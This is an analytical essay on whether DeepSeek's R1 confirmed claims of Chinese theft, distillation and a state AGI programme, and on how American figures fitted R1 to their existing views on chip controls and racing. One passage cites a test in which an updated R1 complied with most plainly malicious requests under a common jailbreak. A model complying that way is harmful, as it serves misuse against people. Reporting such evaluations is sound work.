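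That forecast is now getting its first test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The company still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. If Chinese developers fall steadily further behind while their supply of chips holds up, the case that they depend on distillation will be much stronger. But new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so the effects of the chip limits and the distillation safeguards will be difficult to separate.

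### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI had trained its own models on huge amounts of other people's writing without permission, and 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* compared this to what DeepSeek was accused of doing. The comparison is a fair reason to have less sympathy for OpenAI. The two cases differ legally, because OpenAI's customers agree to its terms when they open an account, whereas most authors never had any dealings with OpenAI. But OpenAI's past conduct has no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled its models.

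### The verdict on the theft claim

R1 did not vindicate the theft claim as people worded it in 2024. Aschenbrenner expected spies to take algorithms and weights from American laboratories. Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek used either for R1, and OpenAI, which had good reason to report such a theft, accused DeepSeek of something else. Such thefts do happen. Toner described a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology, though she did not attribute the attack to China. The Ding case shows that insiders take secrets too. Neither case has any known connection to DeepSeek.

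A looser claim, that Chinese companies would benefit from American models without permission, has held up well for 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's account is detailed, several companies have independently reported the same pattern, and China's government has defended the practice. For R1, the claim is plausible but unproven. Most likely, DeepSeek developed its reasoning method itself, its base model picked up a good deal of text generated by OpenAI's models from the web, and some of its staff also used those models in ways that broke the terms of service. It is unknown how much that use contributed to R1, but the replications suggest that R1 could have reached roughly the same scores in mathematics and programming without it.

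## Whether R1 came from a Chinese state effort to reach AGI

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that wants to build AGI. It is tempting to conclude that China was trying to build AGI and that R1 was an early result. But a Chinese AI company and its government can be related in several ways:

- Private ambition: the company seeks AGI for its own reasons and with its own money.
- Subsidy: the government supports AI through investment funds, tax breaks or cheap computing, usually for many companies and many kinds of AI.
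- Power of command: the government can give the company orders, whether or not it does.
- A national AGI programme: the government adopts AGI as a goal, supplies the money and computers, and directs the work.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning was about a national AGI programme. Chinese subsidies for AI were already well known, since China had published a national AI plan in 2017, and few people doubted that the state could give companies orders. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese officials stopped the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion between 2020 and 2022. The state could have ordered DeepSeek to build R1, but having that power doesn't show that it used it.

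### DeepSeek's money and aims before R1

Liang explained his plans in two interviews with Waves, a Chinese technology publication. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he told 于 (2023), "We're going to do AGI." The money would come from High-Flyer's research budget, and he said the fund could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. High-Flyer had already spent about 1.2 billion yuan on two large computers. Liang had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted commercial products and a way to cash out, which did not suit a company planning basic research.

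High-Flyer was still providing all of DeepSeek's funding in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the second interview. Liang said in the interview that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding" on Western research. He was explaining why he ran his own company as he did, though a government planner could have said the same. He thought Chinese firms had enough capital but lacked the confidence to innovate.

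Later financial records support his account. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports from a regulatory filing that DeepSeek did not raise money from outside investors until 2026. So no state fund is known to have owned part of the company when it built R1. DeepSeek may have had smaller help, such as the tax relief China offers many technology firms, but there is little public evidence of anything larger.

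This made DeepSeek unusual. Local governments supply roughly 80 percent of the investment in Chinese technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. If R1 had come from a more typical start-up, state money would probably have been behind it, and the argument would be about how much that money mattered.

China set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from state sources. The fund received approval on 17 January 2025, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. R1 came out three days later, so the fund can't have paid for the model.

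### Whether open weights fit a secret programme

A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have good reason to hide its best methods. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model, so American companies could study both immediately.

Liang had planned to publish long before R1. In 2023 he said DeepSeek would share most of its training results so that a few people and companies would not monopolize the technology. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect, and that secrecy gave only temporary protection. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team.

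One phrase from that interview sounds more political in some translations than in others. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, quotes Liang as saying a company that opens its work "will have soft power", a term people normally use about countries. ChinaTalk translates the phrase as "cultural attraction", which fits the context better because he was discussing what motivates technical staff.

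A state could also want open weights, because free Chinese models win foreign users and take business from American companies that charge for theirs. R1's open release is therefore good evidence against a secret programme but weaker evidence against any state involvement. DeepSeek's early commitment to openness is stronger evidence, because Liang announced it twenty months before R1, when the company had no strong model to use for influence abroad.

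### Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

DeepSeek released R1 at around noon on 20 January 2025, and Liang then left for a symposium with Premier Li Qiang at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, according to Geopolitechs. He was the only guest from a language-model company.

The guest list makes the timing of Liang's meeting with the premier look less suspicious. The premier was collecting comments on the government's annual work report, and the eight other guests included an Olympic gymnast, a hospital's deputy director and the head of the National Center for Ancient Book Protection. The head of Baidu had attended a similar meeting a year earlier, and the head of MiniMax, according to Yicai's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, attended one in January 2026. The invitation meant that officials thought Liang was worth hearing, and they must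 have sent it before R1 was public. ChinaTalk took it as a sign that top policymakers had now noticed a company that had been "under the radar domestically".

Four weeks later Xi Jinping held a symposium for private entrepreneurs, the first since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). State media confirmed that Liang attended, as The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* reported. This was a much greater honour, but the meeting was not about AGI either. Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), presents it as an effort to encourage private business in general, and the guests included the heads of a carmaker and an agricultural company.

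State media praised DeepSeek without giving the government credit for it. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published a profile praising the company as a place for long-term research driven by curiosity. The Carnegie Endowment described China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by what the country's developers had done. This is an outsider's impression, but surprise would be an odd reaction if R1 had come from the leaders' own programme.

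### What the state did with DeepSeek afterwards

The government then began to use its power over the company. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly started screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Officials also told leading Chinese AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

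These measures were meant to keep people and knowledge in China. They did not dictate what DeepSeek built. They seem inconsistent with the company's habit of publishing its work, but officials were presumably worried about the practical know-how that papers leave out. This is how a government might treat a private company that it has only recently begun to see as a national asset.

Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models. The Carnegie Endowment says this was partly because provincial officials wanted to attract investment and look competent, even though many of their governments were deep in debt. Private investors were less excited, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) called much of the rush a fad.

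The local projects fell under AI+, a national campaign to bring AI into ordinary industries and public services. Doctors used DeepSeek's models to help with treatment plans, hotels used them for customer service, and officials used them in searches for missing people. The leadership had announced AI+ at an economic conference in 2024, before R1. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as "more like a policy meme" than a plan, because it did not divide the work among ministries. Such a campaign does not require AGI, because it can use existing models.

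The national AI fund is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Two ministries set it up to invest in AI infrastructure and advanced technology, according to *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025). But its capital was about an eighth of what Meta alone had said it might spend in 2025. Beijing has put far more into AI and chips over the years (tens of billions of dollars, by Anthropic's estimate), but most of that effort was not aimed at AGI.

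### State investors in 2026

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion himself and the national AI fund put in 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, the fund's 1 billion buys about 0.3 percent of the company.

The other investors had no voting rights and could not sell for five years, but the fund was exempt from both restrictions, according to Emirates 24|7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not verify. ChinaTalk had warned in January 2025 that official recognition might bring "golden shares", small state holdings that carry special powers. The fund's stake looks a little like a golden share, but ordinary votes on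 0.3 percent of the company would not let the government overrule Liang.

More state money arrived in the second round, which appeared in company registration records in November. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes the investors as including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the new investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. The state-owned phone company China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, part of a state-owned financial group, each supplied about 7.7 percent of the money. Each of them therefore has an indirect stake of roughly:

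0.077 × 0.173 ≈ 1.3 percent

Including the national fund's holding, the Chinese state's main stakes in DeepSeek come to about 3 percent, and there are smaller ones such as China Telecom's. The state is not known to have had a financial interest in the company in January 2025, but it now has one, and the company's declared aim is AGI. Private companies and Liang supplied most of the money.

In a four-hour meeting with investors, the minutes of which leaked in late July, Liang said the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek failed, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk doesn't take this literally, since he was trying to reassure investors that he would be careful with money. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. This is more informative than Liang's remark, because if Beijing were running an AGI programme around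 DeepSeek, the company would probably get priority for China's scarce chips.

### Whether American alarm woke Beijing

The AI+ campaign, the national fund and the premier's invitation show some official interest before the American reaction to R1, when Nvidia's shares fell. The meeting with Xi, the controls on staff and the rush to install DeepSeek's models came afterwards.

R1 almost certainly caused some of this, because the reported controls on investors and recruiters targeted DeepSeek specifically, and local governments were installing its models.

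The evidence that American alarm made a difference is much weaker. Such an effect is plausible, because Chinese officials would have seen from the record fall in an American company's shares how much foreigners feared DeepSeek, and many officials can't judge a technical paper. But they could also see R1's scores and its popularity, and the Carnegie Endowment attributes the leaders' new confidence to what the model could do. A speech or internal document that gave the American reaction as a reason for the new measures would be good evidence. Without one, the case rests on the order of events, and China's weak economy gave Xi obvious other reasons to meet with entrepreneurs.

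### How well American descriptions fit

In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek was "state-controlled". Most readers would take this to mean that the Chinese state ran the company, and there is no good public evidence that it did when DeepSeek built R1. The phrase is defensible if it means only that the government can give DeepSeek orders, but that is true of every company in China. The description became somewhat more accurate after the controls on DeepSeek's investors and staff.

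In June 2025, an unnamed State Department official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. The official claimed this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reported that the official also accused the company of sharing user data with Beijing's surveillance system.

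TVB News' *US official* (2025) mentions more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement records, which were the main public support for the military charge. These references show that the armed forces were interested in DeepSeek's models, but not that the company helped them, because anyone can download the weights. The official may have had secret evidence of direct help. DeepSeek was also accused of using shell companies to get around the chip controls, but the official would not say whether it had succeeded, according to Taipei Times (2025).

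Later American accounts also describe military use. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports a January 2026 letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military "later used". If true, this is a serious matter for export policy, but it is poor evidence about where R1 came from, because armies buy plenty of technology that they did not commission. ChatGPT, for example, did not begin as a Pentagon project, although OpenAI works for the Pentagon.

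Amodei was more careful. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed to be "smart, curious researchers", but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". This agrees with Liang's interviews and with the later reports about passports. But Amodei could have written it about any Chinese laboratory before R1 existed, so the model's release did not confirm it. His company's 2026 paper goes further and describes Chinese laboratories as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control". The Party clearly has jurisdiction over them, but "control" could mean anything from being able to intervene to directing their work every day.

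### The verdict on the state-effort claim

R1 did not vindicate the claim that China was mounting a national drive to reach AGI. A hedge fund paid for the model, the fund's founder had already stated his aims and his commitment to openness publicly, and the government became more closely involved later. *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (Dubow, January 2025) quoted the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that China was "very much not acting like the stakes are as high" as many American researchers believed.

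R1 also came earlier than Aschenbrenner's account suggests. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "the picture could start looking very different" if and when the Party mobilized, but the picture changed before that happened. This doesn't refute his view that mobilization would make China competitive, but it shows that China could get within months of the best public American models without it. People who cite R1 as proof that the Party had begun to take AGI seriously are crediting a private company's success to a Party decision that nobody has shown was made.

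Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that this makes the danger worse, because if one hedge fund could get so close, a mobilized state might do much better. That worry is reasonable, but it assumes that state involvement would help. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Chinese leaders have tended to tighten control over technology companies when they felt confident, as they did in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's researchers spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves, and a government programme might not allow that.

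The forecast that China will eventually mount such a drive may still come true. State investors now own a small part of DeepSeek, and officials watch its staff, but this is more like the treatment of a national champion than a Manhattan Project. DeepSeek has continued to release its models openly since R1. If the state ordered it to stop publishing or sent it most of China's best chips, that would be much stronger evidence of a national AGI programme than R1 was.

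## Who changed their view after R1 and who did not

In the two weeks after R1's release, Americans cited it as a reason to ban more chips, ban fewer, raise tariffs, cut AI regulation or end all AI trade with China. Most of them had wanted the same thing before the release, so R1 can't have persuaded them, though they may still have been right.

### Retrofitting and two things that resemble it

A correct prediction is easy to confuse with retrofitting, which means citing an event as proof of a view one would have held even if the opposite had happened. In his last week in office, Jake Sullivan argued that the United States was only six to 18 months ahead of China in AI, according to WFIN's *DeepSeek fallout*. DeepSeek's V3 model was already public by then, which gave him some evidence to go on. But he can fairly claim credit, because the gap has averaged about seven months since 2023 and a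 two-year gap would have shown that he was wrong.

R1 also gave some people no reason to change their view. Max Tegmark argued in October 2024 that the United States and China would both lose a race to AGI because nobody knew how to control it. He could repeat this argument in February 2025 without changing it to fit R1, as long as he did not present R1 as proof.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, is the clearest case of someone retrofitting R1 to an existing view. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) reports his claim that R1 proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's AI safety rules, which Trump had done on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released the model. Sacks believed that the rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. He would hardly have concluded that the rules were harmless if R1 had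 been a poor model. Meyer pointed out that China had adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies, and Lawfare traces Chinese regulation of AI back to 2021.

### The companies

Amodei called for stronger chip controls two weeks before R1's release and again nine days after it, in an essay that mostly defends that view. He argued that DeepSeek's models were in line with an expected fall in costs and were therefore no reason to lift the controls.

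His claim that the controls were more important than they had been a week earlier is harder to justify, because an expected event shouldn't change anyone's mind much. But he also wrote that DeepSeek's engineers were very talented and showed why China was a serious competitor. If Chinese engineers are about as good as American ones, chips are one of the few American advantages left, and protecting that advantage matters more. By the same reasoning, a weak R1 should have made the controls somewhat less important.

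Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, though he thought people were exaggerating the threat to American AI leadership. He did not mention in his essay that DeepSeek published its weights, which is probably the biggest commercial difference between the two companies.

In his first reaction to R1, on the evening of 27 January, Altman called it impressive, welcomed the competition and promised to "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. He did not mention China, although six months earlier he had described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI with no third option.

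OpenAI returned to that theme on 13 March in its submission to the White House, which was drawing up an AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that R1's abilities were at best on par with several American models. He thought it mattered as a gauge of the competition, and that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He asked the government to:

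- shield AI companies from state laws, since state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year;
- protect their freedom to train on copyrighted material;
- help build data centres and power supply;
- adopt AI faster in its own agencies;
- promote American AI abroad, and revise the AI diffusion rule to put more countries in the top tier.

Lehane wrote that these proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, with an update on copyright. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint a week before R1, so it was using new evidence to support old requests. This was not unusual, since Just Security found concern about Chinese progress in nearly every submission.

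OpenAI changed its mind about open weights. On 31 January 2025 Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and in August it published two open-weight models. R1 probably influenced the change. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because its customers could now get a good reasoning model for free.

Nvidia did not change its position. It had opposed the diffusion rule before R1, and export controls reduce its sales regardless of how good Chinese models are.

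The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world", in posts that Brookings quoted. His firm invests in AI start-ups, many of which benefit from free models. The two descriptions fit together badly, since the Soviet Union did not publish its rocket designs, and neither implies a particular policy. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called the Sputnik comparison hyperbole. It said that America had responded to the real Sputnik by founding NASA, without cancelling its export controls on satellite equipment.

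### The politicians

Trump told House Republicans on 27 January that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He added that it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might get the same results for less money (The Hill's *Trump*). He did not scale back Stargate, which he had announced six days earlier.

On the same day, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that the tariffs clashed with the president's AI plans because they would make American data centres much more expensive. Trump's policy on selling chips to China later changed in both directions within a year, which R1 can't explain. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes his decision to allow some sales in exchange for a share of the revenue as hedging.

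At his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said that Nvidia's chips drove DeepSeek's model and that DeepSeek had "found their ways around" the controls (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'*, 2025). He also told the senators, "They stole things, they broke in" (The Washington Times, 2025). This went well beyond OpenAI's accusation of distillation.

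Lutnick wanted to back export controls with tariffs, the president's favourite policy. AFP reported that he compared controls without tariffs to a game of whack-a-mole. R1 gives little support for adding tariffs, since a tariff on Chinese goods does not stop a Chinese company from buying or smuggling American chips. Lutnick also promised rigorous restrictions, but within a year the administration had agreed to license sales of H20 and H200 chips to China.

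Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had written the bill to ban TikTok from federal devices, went furthest. His bill of 29 January would have banned importing AI technology from China, exporting it there, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI (Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025)). Only the import ban depends on R1's quality, because it would matter only if Americans wanted to use Chinese models. It would also have made it harder for Americans to learn from DeepSeek's published work. WTFVote's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) records no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

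### The experts

Brookings did not change its policy position after R1. It had already objected to chip controls because of the black market in chips and the ease of using chips in another country. After R1, it added a third objection, that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more inventive. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, though Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings.

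Before R1 came out, Eric Schmidt had already given up his spring 2024 estimate of a long American lead. In March 2025 he co-wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang against a Manhattan Project for AGI, arguing that rivals would probably retaliate or sabotage it. His alarm about China did not turn into support for an all-out race. Schmidt has money at stake because he invests in AI and defence companies.

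In her 2026 Senate testimony, Helen Toner praises Chinese researchers and seems to rate their work more highly than she did in her 2023 article. One would expect that change from a sceptic after three years of good Chinese models.

### If R1 had been weak

The last column of the table is a guess at how each person would have responded if DeepSeek's January 2025 model had scored no better than GPT-4 and its weakness had become just as famous. The people listed left a fair amount of evidence on which to base these guesses.

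| Who | Policy after R1 | Reasons after R1 | Interest at stake | Likely policy after a weak R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Same: tighter chip controls | More weight on the skill of Chinese engineers | Anthropic competes with DeepSeek | Same, with credit to the controls |
| Altman and OpenAI | Mostly the same, but warmer towards open weights | R1 as evidence of a narrow lead | Regulation, copyright, data centres, customers | Mostly the same; open weights less likely |
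| Schmidt | Against a Manhattan Project for AGI | Had changed his estimate of China before R1 | Investments in AI and defence | Unclear; perhaps a return to his spring estimate |
| Andreessen | None in his posts | None given | Investments in AI start-ups | No Sputnik comparison |
| Nvidia | Same: fewer controls | Same | Chip sales | Same |
| Brookings | Same: looser controls | Added the scarcity argument | Donations from technology companies | Same, without the new argument |
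| Tegmark | Same: no race to AGI | Same | Campaigns against the race | Same |
| Trump | Same in January 2025 | Hoped AI would get cheaper | His record on American leadership | Same |
| Lutnick | Same: tariffs and controls | Added the charge of theft | Senate confirmation | Same |
| Hawley | New bill, old aim | R1 as the occasion | Reputation as an opponent of China | Same, perhaps without the import ban |

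Hardly anyone would have recommended a different policy if R1 had been weak. Most of these commentators would have talked about something else instead. Retrofitting works largely because commentators can wait for an event that suits their argument and stay quiet about the others.

R1 most clearly changed the behaviour of the investors who sold Nvidia's shares. They were wrong about the demand for chips, but they did respond to what they took to be the evidence.

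### Whether the case for controls fits any outcome

Amodei wrote on 29 January that the mix of chips DeepSeek reportedly owned showed the export controls were "actually working and adapting". Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who rarely agrees with Hawley, joined him in a letter to Lutnick on 3 February, which said it was "beyond dispute" that DeepSeek was "an export control failure" (Warren and Hawley 2025). They blamed the Commerce Department for giving in to Nvidia's lobbying and leaving the H800 on sale. Amodei, Warren and Hawley all wanted the government to restrict the H20, as did the Foundation for American Innovation. The two leaders of the House committee on China asked for a review of controls on the chips DeepSeek needed (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025)).

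Critics of the controls say that advocates treat Chinese companies' struggles as evidence that the controls work and their successes as a reason to add more. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* makes the first argument, calling Chinese companies' resort to inferior chips "direct evidence" of the friction that officials wanted to cause. The Foundation for American Innovation made the second argument in the title of its piece.

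For beliefs, the charge rests on simple arithmetic. What someone believes before an event has to equal the average of what they would believe after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

belief before = P(strong R1) × belief after a strong R1 + P(weak R1) × belief after a weak R1

An advocate of chip controls cannot consistently expect to become more confident in them whether R1 turns out to be strong or weak. Suppose the advocate is 50 percent confident that the controls are worth having, and sees a 40 percent chance that R1 will be strong. If a strong R1 would raise that confidence to 60 percent, a weak one must lower it to about 43 percent, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.43 ≈ 0.5.

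A policy is different because it can be right after either outcome. A doctor may keep a patient on a drug if the patient's blood pressure falls and raise the dose if it doesn't. This is reasonable as long as some blood pressure reading would persuade the doctor that the drug doesn't work.

Several advocates did name such a condition. CSIS conceded in a March 2025 report that R1 partly reflected failures in the early controls. It said future success depended on the United States stopping large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a viable alternative to American chips. Either effort could fail, and the Supermicro case suggests that the effort against smuggling partly has.

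Others argued that the controls needed more time. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET told Meyer that they had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to take effect. The Foundation for American Innovation expected the American lead in hardware to become "clear and compounding" as China's stockpiled chips aged. Bresnick's two years are nearly over, and in spring 2026 Chinese models were still only about four to eight months behind, much as before. This is weak evidence against the argument, but Washington has meanwhile agreed to let Nvidia sell China better chips, so the argument was never fully tested.

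Barath Harithas proposed a more exact measure of whether the export controls work in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He complained that people hail the controls one moment and vilify them the next because nobody has defined success. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He considered these totals less important than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single company to match the largest American training runs. He thought China could already do this for runs of around 100,000 chips, and might still manage it at 500,000 or more. He expected it to fall behind once one model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. On this measure, the controls would have failed if a Chinese company trained a frontier model on millions of chips in 2030.

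### The test applied to Anthropic in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic still supported the policy Amodei had defended in January 2025, but some of its reasons had changed. Amodei had thought DeepSeek had nearly as many resources as American companies, whereas Anthropic now said that a shortage of computing power was what limited Chinese companies. It had also added distillation to its explanation of why China was close behind the United States.

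Defending an old policy with new reasons is a warning sign, but these reasons have some basis. Anthropic had since caught Chinese companies using Claude on a large scale, and the gap in chips had probably grown.

Jeffrey Ding, another of the three researchers behind the 2023 article, was harsher. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI, he compared the company's position to religious dogma and accused it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. One passage in Anthropic's paper supports his accusation. Anthropic cites Chinese executives' complaints about the chip shortage as confirmation that the controls work, but attributes the opposite view mainly to Communist Party officials and state media, who it thinks are probably trying to influence American policy.

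The executives have motives too, since a chip shortage is a good excuse for a disappointing model and complaining might get the controls relaxed. Not all the doubters are officials, either. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates a rebuttal of Amodei by a Chinese AI engineer, who thought export controls could not determine who wins the competition, though they might change its pace.

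Ding's charge is less fair to Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. That forecast is weak because it depends on the United States first closing the loopholes and stopping distillation. No government will ever stop all smuggling or copying, so if the lead turns out to be six months, Anthropic could reply that some loopholes were still open. The forecast would be much easier to test if Anthropic said how much leakage it allows for. The American limits on renting chips abroad, which began on 19 November 2026, offer a partial test. If enforcement is reasonably good and the gap has not grown by the end of 2027, Anthropic should become less confident in its forecast.

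### Whether the case against controls fits any outcome

Opponents of the controls can fit either result to their position just as easily. When Chinese models are good, opponents can say the controls have failed or backfired. If the models had been poor, they could have said that China was no threat and that American companies were giving up sales for nothing. Brookings made the point about lost sales in the same commentary where it argued that controls may speed up China's progress.

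In late 2025, Scott Alexander proposed a test of the scarcity argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If a shortage of chips makes Chinese companies stronger, then American safety rules a hundred times stricter than any proposed should also make American companies stronger, because they would raise costs and leave less money for chips. He found that people who make the scarcity argument abandon it when faced with this implication. The same objection applies to Brookings, because it wanted an "innovation-friendly" regulatory climate in the United States.

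Opponents could answer that a chip shortage pushes engineers towards a useful problem, unlike filling in forms. But then they should expect Chinese models to need less computing power than American ones of the same quality. Alexander saw no strong evidence of this in either DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2. The prediction has done badly so far, and few opponents seem to have changed their minds because of it.

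Brookings also predicted that China will "inevitably" make its own leading chips, but it gave no date, so the prediction can't be proven wrong. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a more testable claim, that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China or buy America time, and not only because of smuggling. If America's lead widened steadily under well-enforced controls, that would count against the claim.

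### From "China is close" to "America must race"

R1 did show that China was close. Getting from there to the race conclusion takes at least five more premises:

1. Extremely powerful AI will arrive soon enough for a lead of some months to matter.
2. Hurrying would widen the American lead, instead of speeding up both countries.
3. The winner could control what it had built.
4. An American victory would be much better for the world than a Chinese one.
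5. No agreement with China would do better than racing.

R1's scores have no bearing on the first premise. In January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that much of chip policy depends on how near superintelligence is, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. Sullivan opposed loosening controls, while Brookings thought loosening them might be right if superintelligence is far off.

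R1 is slight evidence against the second premise, because OpenAI's progress had made it easier for DeepSeek to follow. If a follower can stay a few months behind, a leader that hurries causes both to have a dangerous system sooner.

The forum user alesziegler combined the third and fourth premises in *alesziegler's quick takes*. In this view, chip controls make sense only to someone who is very confident that superintelligence built in America would turn out well and less confident about one built in China. alesziegler prefers the American political system but doesn't have that confidence. The argument is a little overstated, since someone could also support controls to slow the whole field down.

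Anthropic offers some evidence for the fourth premise. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that American companies do more to prevent misuse, but they don't show that anyone could control a superintelligence.

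A reader can accept all five premises without learning what racing involves. Lehane used China's closeness to argue against state AI laws. His example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024, so it never applied to the companies DeepSeek had caught up with.

Alexander compared the sizes of the effects. He estimated that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would cut a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Selling China advanced chips could cut it to about twofold. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, these advantages translate into time as follows:

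| American advantage in computing power | Resulting lead |
| --- | --- |
| 10-fold | About 20 months |
| 9.8-fold, with safety laws | About 20 months, less five days |
| 2-fold, with chip sales | 6 months |

The figures are rough, but 14 months is far longer than five days. Alexander pointed out that Sacks and others had cited the race with China as a reason to oppose safety laws while supporting chip exports. Someone who cared mainly about the race would do the reverse.

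The same closeness also supports a case for cooperation. While China seemed years behind, the United States could have paused for a year on its own and stayed ahead. With a lead of seven months it can't, so a pause longer than that needs China's agreement. Anthropic warns in its own paper that a close race could make companies less careful and governments reluctant to regulate them. Altman's promise to bring forward some releases, made on the day Nvidia's shares fell, is a small example of this pressure, although a company can release a model earlier without testing it less.

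Anthropic, by contrast, supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they would go best if the United States first built a large lead, which would give it more influence. That may be true of a country that can be pressed into a deal, but a country far behind has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it there. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.
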